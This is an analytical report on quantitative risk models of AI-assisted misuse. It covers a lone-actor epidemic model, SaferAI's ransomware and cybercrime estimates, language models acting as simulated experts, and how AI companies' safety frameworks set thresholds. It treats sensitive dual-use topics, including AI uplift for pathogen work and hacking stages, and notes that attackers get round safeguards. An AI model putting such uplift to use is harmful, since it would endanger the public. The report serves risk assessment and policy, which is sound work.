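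Righetti's first AI scenario, "AI Lab & Ops Coach", starts with the results of two hypothetical trials. In the laboratory trial, 100 science graduates have three months and $100,000 each to make a virus of moderate difficulty. Some have the best available AI without safeguards, and the others have the internet and AI systems from 2023. The best AI raises the success rate from about 1% to 11%. In the planning trial, judges rate attack plans written by graduates with AI "satisfactory", or seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's earlier study.

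A trial with 50 people in each group would detect a rise from 1% to 11% only about a third of the time. Righetti asks readers to assume that a second team has replicated the result.

He then changes several parameters. The table adds the changes one at a time, using his central values.

| Change | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
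| Everyone else's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| Biology PhDs' rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Intent doubles among graduates and everyone else | 1.14% |

The total is close to the reported 1.05%. Science graduates now account for about 60% of the risk, PhDs for about 21% and everyone else for about 18%. The laboratory trial would directly support only the first change, which triples the risk. The other changes are judgements about what else would happen, and they produce two thirds of the increase.

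Each of those judgements is plausible. An AI system that can guide a chemistry graduate through the work would probably help a trained biologist too, and an easier attack should attract more people. But Righetti has no data on how much intent would rise, and some reviewers left their estimates of intent unchanged because they thought any number would be too speculative. Without the increase in intent, the scenario's risk is about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

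Operational success stays the same even though the scenario includes AI help with planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI makes the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but it also brings less capable people to that stage, who would otherwise have failed in the laboratory. The planning trial therefore has no separate effect on the central estimate.

Adding the trial result directly to the population's success rate also assumes that attackers are as persistent as paid volunteers. Volunteers have a reason to stay for three months, but on his persistence curve only about a third of would-be attackers would last that long. If AI adds ten percentage points to the success rate of that third and nothing for anyone else, the overall rate for science graduates rises to about 4%, not 11%, and the scenario's total falls to about 0.7%. If intent also stays constant, the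 total falls to about 0.5%. These figures may understate AI's effect, because people who continue for longer could gain more than ten points and early progress might keep others going.

In a second scenario, AI can also help identify a more dangerous virus. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and average deaths rise to 10 million. Righetti reports a yearly risk of 1.3% and 52,000 deaths a year. Most of the extra harm comes from epidemics being more severe rather than more frequent.

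Righetti also varied the parameters for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success, to 10%, left the total below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their intent rate, to one per million, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000, because the tenfold rise in ability multiplies the 33-fold rise in intent. A company that tests only ability could therefore miss much of the increase if a well-publicised AI system also encourages more people to try.

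### Why the reported deaths are lower than the product

Multiplying the central values gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline (0.16% of 2.5 million) and 28,000 in the first AI scenario. Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000, about half as many. His figures are lower because they are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, while the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean.

Suppose two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Each has a median of 10 and a mean of 37. Their product has a median of 100 and a mean of 1,369. Multiplying the median of one by the mean of the other gives 370, which is neither the median nor the mean of the product.

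Righetti uses lognormal distributions, which are skewed, for many of his inputs. A lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million has a median of about 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics pull its mean up to about 2.7 million. His central intent rates, by contrast, lie near the medians of their ranges, so the estimate of 4,000 deaths combines medians with a mean.

Adding the groups together causes a smaller discrepancy. Righetti's simulated chances of an attack in a year are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but he reports about 1% for all three together. With skewed distributions, the median of a total can be well above the sum of the medians, because any of the three groups could turn out to be much more dangerous than expected.

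Righetti calls his figures "expected deaths", but they are medians, and an expected value is a mean. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 in the first AI scenario. These figures are rough because the mean depends on how the simulation treats the most extreme cases. The headline increase of 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion and compares with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, is the difference between two medians. Given his assumptions, it is probably too low to use in a decision based on average harm.

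### Putting trial results into the model

When Righetti wrote, he knew of no public laboratory study of how well non-experts perform. The trial by Hong and colleagues has since estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success at a typical task. Multiplying the laboratory success of both groups without a PhD by 1.42 raises the baseline from 0.16% to about 0.18%. Using 2.62, the top of the trial's credible interval, raises it to 0.23%. Even the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for biology tasks on a computer would raise it only to about 0.29%.

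These increases are small because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk, and the calculation does not change the risk they pose. The calculation also assumes that AI has no effect on intent or on the practical obstacles.

These results are only illustrative. The 1.42 ratio is for one typical task, but an attacker has to complete several in a row. If AI gave the same independent advantage at each of three tasks, the combined increase would be 2.9-fold and the risk would be 0.24%, but the few people who completed the whole workflow in the trial showed no such advantage. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and the ratio for the much more capable models now available is unknown.

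The trial is also relevant to the baseline, because 6.6% of volunteers without AI completed the core workflow in eight weeks, whereas the model assumes 1% for science graduates. Using 6.6% for graduates would double the baseline to about 0.34%. This comparison is generous to attackers, who would lack the equipped laboratory the volunteers had. Still, experts in the Williams survey put a graduate's chance at 0.8% after three months, and the trial is some evidence that experts underestimated what beginners can do with only the internet.

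The trial found no sign of the first AI scenario's ten-point increase, and its completion rates are compatible with an improvement of at most about seven points. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of Righetti's laboratory threshold, at least under the trial's conditions.

### What eleven reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published work took different positions, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers read a draft, gave a range for every parameter, and saw what their numbers implied. They could then give a final estimate that differed from the model's result, and could revise their answers after seeing one another's.

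| Median estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | Six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk, first AI scenario | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths a year, first AI scenario | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers agreed fairly well with Righetti about the baseline but expected AI to add less. One reason is that they thought AI would raise the number of people capable of an attack from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas in Righetti's simulation it rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The reviewers' medians are not fully consistent, since the risk triples while deaths rise by only 40%. This can happen when the median for each question comes from a different person.

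The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, and some may have anchored on his. Their answers also differed so much that, for some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people and a factor of a thousand for deaths.

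Some comments questioned the model's structure. One reviewer could not estimate operational success separately from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Another pointed out that someone good at the science may be terrible at secrecy, a fair objection to assuming that laboratory skill helps with the practical obstacles. Several reviewers thought PhD biologists would cause far deadlier epidemics than graduates, by a factor of 100 or more in one estimate. If they are right, the model understates how much of the expected harm comes from experts and overstates what AI adds by helping beginners.

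The respondents to the larger Williams survey had not seen Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% a year to about 2% under the closest comparable AI scenario. This is a more independent check, although Righetti had used other answers from the same survey to set his parameters. The survey's question was also not limited to lone actors.

### Objections to the model

The most thorough sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), predates the model. It examined four early studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Three were the student exercise and the RAND and OpenAI trials described earlier. In the fourth, Anthropic reported a "minor" benefit from Claude 3 but gave too little detail to judge it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk.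 They argued that information is only an early step, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They also found that specialised biological AI tools performed unreliably and still required expert users.

Righetti's model analyses the whole chain from an idea to a release, as Peppin and colleagues recommended. A chatbot that answers biology questions better but doesn't help anyone succeed in a laboratory changes none of his parameters. His AI estimate is conditional on a trial finding a ten-point increase. A sceptic could accept the calculation and still doubt that any AI system has such an effect, and the trial by Hong and colleagues supports that doubt for the models of mid-2025.

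The sceptics' evidence on planning is out of date. The newest model they cite is OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and later trials found that AI substantially improved written plans. They also treat the lack of a significant result in early trials as evidence that AI adds no meaningful risk, but those trials were too small to show that.

Their demand for better evidence is harder for Righetti to meet. He separates the steps, but the values he gives them are mostly judgements, some based on private sources. The studies and reviews in this debate are also less independent than their number suggests. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, worked on three of the four studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, and its owner, Rocco Casagrande, was one of Righetti's six expert reviewers. This overlap does not make anyone's estimate wrong.

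Another objection is that the model covers the wrong attackers. almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the power-law model described earlier. They argue that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups.

Righetti acknowledges that his scenario is only one route to harm. He chose lone actors partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. That is a good reason to study them, but it does not show that they account for most of the risk AI adds. His model does not cover a group of 20 people with a few million dollars. Such groups are far rarer than lone individuals, but they can divide up the work and replace members who lose interest, so their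 success rate and persistence would need separate estimates.

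## Models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Righetti had to estimate the frequency of an event that no lone actor is known to have caused. There is more data on cybercrime, because criminals attack companies all the time and security firms record many of the victims and much of the money taken. The usual motive is profit, so the number of people who attempt attacks depends partly on what they can earn, and it can rise quickly if attacks get easier.

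One attacker can also try many times. In an example from SaferAI's cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a criminal gang attempts 200 attacks a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them, or about 13. The chance of at least one success is so close to 100% that calculating it isn't useful. SaferAI instead estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars.

The records still have large gaps, as they do for terrorist plots. Attackers say little about their failures, some victims keep quiet to protect their reputation, and others never notice the attack.

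### Six steps from a benchmark score to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes SaferAI's full method, which begins with choosing scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's lists of these allow about 560 combinations, and it kept nine after removing those that were unrealistic, historically uncommon or too similar to others.

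Three of the nine scenarios involve individuals or small groups. In one, an amateur with up to $1,000 tricks companies into paying invoices to the wrong account. The other two involve crews of one to three people with about $10,000. One crew steals data and demands payment, and the other steals login details to sell. The remaining six scenarios involve gangs of about ten people or highly capable institutions such as state hacking units.

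The second step is to split each scenario into four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, SaferAI divides it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It uses the probability that each stage succeeds given success at the one before, to allow for correlation between stages. The model counts an attack as successful only if the attacker passes every stage, so it leaves out partial successes.

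The baseline comes third, and SaferAI takes it mostly from data that predate widespread use of AI by criminals. A specialist reviewed each baseline model. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, SaferAI sent one of them 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but SaferAI tested only one reviewer, and he might have missed smaller errors.

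The fourth step is to choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI could help. SaferAI chose two from more than 20 it examined. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI pairs each factor with the more relevant benchmark, but the match can be poor. For example, SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark is a good guide to how a ransom negotiation will go.

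In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark results into values for the factors. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had tried this earlier with one benchmark and one factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Each expert assumes that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, then estimates the chance that an attacker with that system completes a given stage. The expert repeats this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which shows how they think risk grows with the system's ability. With ten factors, each expert makes 50 estimates for a single scenario and gives a range and a reason for each.

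The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert, so that an optimist's low estimates do not offset a pessimist's high ones.

### A ransomware gang with and without AI

SaferAI gives a full set of values for one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. These gangs exceed the five-person limit for a small actor. The same calculation would work for a crew of two, but the values would differ because the crew would have fewer resources.

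The values below for AI assume that the gangs have unrestricted access to it. "Late-2025 AI" means a system that matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and OpenAI's o3 on BountyBench. The last column assumes a hypothetical system that can solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
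| Attempts per gang a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running their own software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other stages combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Overall chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
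| Yearly loss | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The AI columns use the most likely values estimated by language models that SaferAI set up to act as experts. SaferAI did not seek new estimates for stages with a baseline of 85% or more, so the table keeps the baseline values for those stages. Damage is the cost of recovery plus the average ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays. At baseline, that is $650,000 plus 30% of $550,000.

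By this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the loss by about 2.4. No single factor more than doubles, but the four increases multiply together. SaferAI calculates each factor's share of the increase from the logarithm of its multiplier, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For the figures in the table, this method attributes about 57% of the increase to a higher chance of success, 21% to more gangs, 13% to greater damage and 8% to more attempts.

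The simulation's most likely yearly loss is not directly comparable with the baseline. With late-2025 AI, it is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million that SaferAI calculates for the baseline with slightly different rounding. This does not mean that AI adds nothing, because the baseline is a simple product, while the $103 million is the peak of a very skewed distribution with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. As with Righetti's estimates of deaths, the simulated figure can be well below the product of the central values. For the overall chance of success, the simulation's peak is 1.6%, compared with 10.4% in the table. SaferAI's main results compare averages. Multiplying the most likely values in every column treats the columns alike, but it is only a rough substitute for that comparison.

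SaferAI could also check its baseline against real earnings, which nobody can do for a model of epidemics. In that baseline, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. SaferAI puts the number of people in this line of crime at around 3,000. If they all earned as much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

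That is reasonably close, but some of the inputs are weak. SaferAI calculated the average ransom of $550,000 by taking a survey figure of $106,000 for companies of this size and multiplying it by about five, because the mean was five times the median in an earlier survey. Estimates of how many victims pay also differ. SaferAI uses 30%, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggests at least 56%, possibly because companies were reporting on their worst attack. Using 56% would raise the baseline loss by about 18%.

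The scenario also covers only ten gangs. SaferAI assumes that the ransomware business includes about 200 gangs of this size and another 500 crews of one or two people, so the $104 million is a small part of the total cost of ransomware.

### What the nine models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that late-2025 AI raises the expected loss in seven of its nine scenarios. This is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

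The two exceptions are ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

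Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 100, with 10 most likely and an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 6 to 18, the average falls to 12. The model therefore records a drop of almost half, although the expert predicted an increase of a fifth. SaferAI found that its simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the same problem may have hidden some of the increase in other scenarios.

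The largest proportional increase was for the lone amateur. According to the simulated experts, AI could already help amateurs research victims and write convincing personal emails. This result is the most relevant to individual misuse, but it is also one of the least supported by evidence, because neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people. The estimate relies on a simulated expert's inferences about persuasion from an AI system's performance on hacking puzzles.

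For small crews that steal data, AI increased the number of attacks but not each attack's chance of success. The most important of the four factors varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract more police attention and require infrastructure that AI does not supply. AI did not clearly help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

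SaferAI compared ransomware attacks on small and large companies to see whether AI would let gangs move on to richer victims. In its model, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. If the model is right, ten-person gangs with AI would mostly carry out more attacks on the small companies they already target.

SaferAI recommends against basing decisions on its exact numbers. It considers the results better suited to showing directions and relative sizes, for example to help decide which defences to strengthen first. That is sensible for comparisons within one scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the problem with ranges can halve one estimate and leave another unchanged.

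### Language models in place of experts

The availability of human experts limits this method. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, such as a professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), such panels are appealing because a language model may have learned enough from technical literature and threat reports to give useful probabilities, and it is cheap enough to use for many more questions.

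SaferAI had human experts and simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario and compared their answers. On the chance of passing each stage, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of a ransom, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts put both the number of gangs and the number of attempts 70% lower, their estimate of the loss would be 9% of the humans' estimate, even if they agreed about everything else. In SaferAI's actual results, the increase in total risk that the humans expected from AI was in some cases more than ten times the increase that the simulated experts expected.

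The calculation in the table uses the simulated experts' values and is therefore the cautious version. It is harder to tell whether the simulated or the human experts are closer to the truth. Agreement with human experts is a poor test of accuracy, because specialists in the Cambridge laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because five characters played by one language model probably share its mistakes. A second round of estimates did not improve their answers, although discussion often improves people's. They sometimes expected a more capable AI system to help attackers less, which makes no sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts were also inconsistent at times. One gave a value for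 AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two systems whose help to criminals SaferAI wanted to measure, so the model was partly estimating its own usefulness. SaferAI had a human specialist check all the simulated estimates for plausibility, which would catch absurd answers but probably not a consistent bias.

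### Does the multiplication add anything?

In an online exchange with SaferAI's researchers, one critic doubted that the model's arithmetic improves on asking experts for the total, because every factor is an expert's guess and multiplying guesses doesn't add evidence. An expert who thinks about the total can also allow for effects that the model leaves out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks become more profitable, or companies spending more on defence if losses grow.

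These effects can be as large as the ones in the model. If AI raises the chance of success by 60% and nothing else changes, losses also rise by 60%. If the higher profits then attract 60% more gangs, losses reach 2.6 times the baseline. If companies respond by improving their defences enough to halve the chance of success, losses fall to 1.3 times the baseline. SaferAI asks its experts how many gangs there would be with AI, so their estimates can allow for new entrants. But the model does not link that number to the chance of success, and it holds defences constant.

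SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts estimating the total yearly damage have to imagine the attackers, the victims and the defences, and two experts may imagine different ones without realising it. Splitting the question up also shows where the risk comes from, which helps a company choose between better backups and faster software updates more than a single total would.

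The critic was not persuaded by the argument that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and a model that imposes one structure on everyone hides that disagreement.

SaferAI has acknowledged part of this problem. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a modeller who uses finer steps has to spell out particular routes to harm, and will miss some that an expert would have allowed for implicitly. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate neighbouring steps, so that the combined result doesn't match any possible attack. SaferAI cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question into parts led to better estimates, but it has not tested this for cybercrime.

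The critic has the stronger argument about the size of the total, at least until somebody runs such a test. But a model with separate factors is more useful than a total for deciding which stage to defend or finding out why two experts disagree, even if the total is more accurate.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the damage from worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, in two ways. In 2025, GovAI built a risk model and also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters directly about total damage. In a scenario where AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write attack code that only elite hackers can write now, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.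 The two methods gave broadly consistent results, with added damage that could reach billions of dollars a year, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because an interim version of GovAI's report informed the survey.

The worm estimates also show that SaferAI's nine scenarios miss rare, extremely damaging attacks. One $10 billion worm would do as much damage as the ransomware gangs in the worked example, working without AI, do in about a century. SaferAI says its method probably understates risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and it recommends modelling such disasters separately.

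### Could recorded losses test the models?

Cybercrime should eventually provide data for testing models of it, which models of epidemics lack. SaferAI accepts that consistent yearly records showing no change in damage would be strong evidence against a model that had predicted a tenfold rise. It had not yet compared its own results with data on real incidents when it published them.

Total losses are too crude a measure for detecting AI's contribution to cybercrime. SaferAI puts the yearly cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the true figure were $500 billion, the $142 million that late-2025 AI adds in the ransomware example would be less than 0.03% of it, and nobody measures the total nearly that precisely. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report that tries to establish a baseline, says that plausible estimates used to differ by several orders of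 magnitude. It narrows that range considerably, but it still fills gaps for many countries by scaling Western figures according to national income. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which introduces the same research, asks whether companies should act once AI has increased cybercrime by 10%. A rise that small would be very hard to detect in totals this uncertain.

Records of a single kind of attack are more promising, though they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Ransomware payments fell by about 36% between 2023 and 2024, according to Chainalysis, even though AI systems were improving. Police disrupted LockBit, a major ransomware gang, in 2024, and victims have become less willing to pay. A rise of 2.4 times would stand out against swings of this size. But the simulated experts expected attempts per gang to rise by only a quarter, even with AI that masters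 both benchmarks, and a rise that small would not stand out.

Timing also makes the main results hard to test. They assume AI systems from late 2025, so most losses in 2025 came too early, and by 2026 attackers could use better systems. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and the newest models then beat that trend as well, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

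Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people think the alarm over Mythos is exaggerated because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The similar scores are a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but they also mean that at least two models are well beyond the ones SaferAI assumed. Attackers who can use them are probably closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one. Losses of five times the baseline in 2026 would therefore not show that SaferAI had underestimated the effect of late-2025 AI.

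Safeguards also complicate the test. SaferAI leaves them out because determined attackers have been able to get round them. But if only 30% of gangs could get full use of an AI system that multiplies their damage by 2.4, total losses would rise by about 42%, not 140%. If losses were smaller than predicted, researchers couldn't tell from the loss figure alone whether safeguards had worked, companies had improved their defences, or the experts had overestimated AI.

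*Global Cybercrime Damages* suggests tracking more specific indicators: AI-written code in malicious software, what criminals say about AI on their forums, and changes in the jobs that fraud operations hire for. These would show how widely criminals use AI, but not how much less damage the same criminals would have done without it. An assessor needs to know both before attributing a change in losses to AI.

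SaferAI also wants to publish predictions before controlled trials of AI-assisted hacking and compare them with the results. A trial can hold the AI system and the defences constant, whereas both keep changing in the real world. It could test the estimates for individual stages, where the human and simulated experts already agree fairly well. They disagree most about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage, and assessors still need records of real crime to test those estimates.

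## How estimates enter decisions about AI systems

AI companies rarely decide whether to release a model by calculating expected attacks or deaths. They write down in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, test each new model for them, and add safeguards if the model has or might have them. These rules, which the companies call safety frameworks, still depend on assumptions about how many people would attempt attacks and how often they would succeed, but the companies mostly leave those assumptions unstated.

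### What three companies promise

The versions in force in December 2026 are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table compares the thresholds most relevant to individuals misusing AI to cause harm with biological or chemical weapons.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
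| Attacker | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Help that counts | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
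| Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Severe", with no figure |
| Probability of harm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the attacker by skill, and Google DeepMind by resources. A biologist with a doctorate and $20,000 therefore fits Google DeepMind's threshold more clearly than the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a higher threshold that covers experts, but it concerns new kinds of weapon. Neither company's thresholds clearly cover a lone specialist who wants help with a known virus, although specialists account for about three quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

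The severity thresholds also exclude a lot of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as severe harm. A computer worm that did $10 billion of damage would exceed that threshold but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the *Preparedness Framework*. The ransomware gangs in SaferAI's example would reach neither threshold, however much they took in a year, because each attack costs the victim less than $1 million.

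Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a statement of risk, since expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. But it includes no number, so two assessors could agree on every value in a risk chain and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's recommendation has the same problem. Under it, developers across the industry would make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A rise from 0.15% to 0.3% a year doubles the risk but adds only 0.15 percentage points, and the policy does not specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters.

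Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says on a web page that these reports "quantify risk", but its policy requires only an assessment of the overall level of risk, which could be given in words rather than numbers.

### Setting a capability threshold from a risk threshold

A company could instead set a limit on risk, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a risk threshold. One example in the paper is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what the system can do, without stating how that is linked to harm.

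Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also recommend that regulators explore setting the risk thresholds, since regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

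A company could use Righetti's central values to turn a regulator's risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose the regulator decides that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic. In Righetti's model, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 0.03 points to that yearly chance. If nothing else changed, the limit would let the graduates' success rate rise from 1% to about 4%. The company could then set its threshold at a three-point rise in a laboratory trial.

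The example also shows three difficulties. First, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in laboratory success from 1% to 4%, and the largest public laboratory trial had 153 people in total. Second, the limit may be too generous, because 0.1 percentage points of annual risk at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is 2,500 expected deaths a year. Third, the result depends heavily on the intent rate. With the rate from Righetti's appendix, which is 30 times lower, the same limit would allow laboratory success to rise by 96 percentage points, so almost no trial result could exceed it.

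A capability threshold still depends on an assumption about how many people would try to cause serious harm. The company makes that assumption once, when it sets the threshold, instead of at each release. If it derives the threshold from a risk limit, it at least has to write the assumption down, so other people can dispute it.

Aircraft regulators can set much smaller limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article with the same title as the paper. Engineers can test the components of such an estimate because aircraft fly millions of hours a year with well-understood parts, but nobody has comparable data on people who want to start epidemics.

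The industry prefers capability thresholds for now. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes them as a compromise because they are only an indirect proxy for risk but are easier for companies to measure. Measurement still involves judgement. Experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most agreed that a company should announce publicly when a model passes one.

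In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's framework warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" at this level, and calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

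OpenAI tightened its controls and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

OpenAI acted in August because of a judgement about what Astra could do, and did not need to estimate how many people would misuse it. A company that acts when it cannot rule out a capability can respond before slow trials finish. Anthropic had done the same in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of its biological test results. But a capability threshold helps much less with the later decision to release, because the company must then judge whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, which a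 list of capabilities does not show. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company will revise the framework to bring its safeguards for training and release together.

### What governments ask for

Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, agree to identify the largest risks from their models, describe how each risk could lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. They may give these estimates as numbers, in bands or in words. They then compare the results with risk tiers they defined in advance, allow a safety margin for error, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

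The Code defines tiers mainly by capability, so a company can comply without publishing a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and cyber misuse. The published tiers describe only what a model can do, and the document contains no estimate that an outsider could check. It does commit OpenAI to recording the conditions that would invalidate its justification. For an assessor, such a condition could be a new trial showing much larger uplift, or a first serious attempt by a lone actor.

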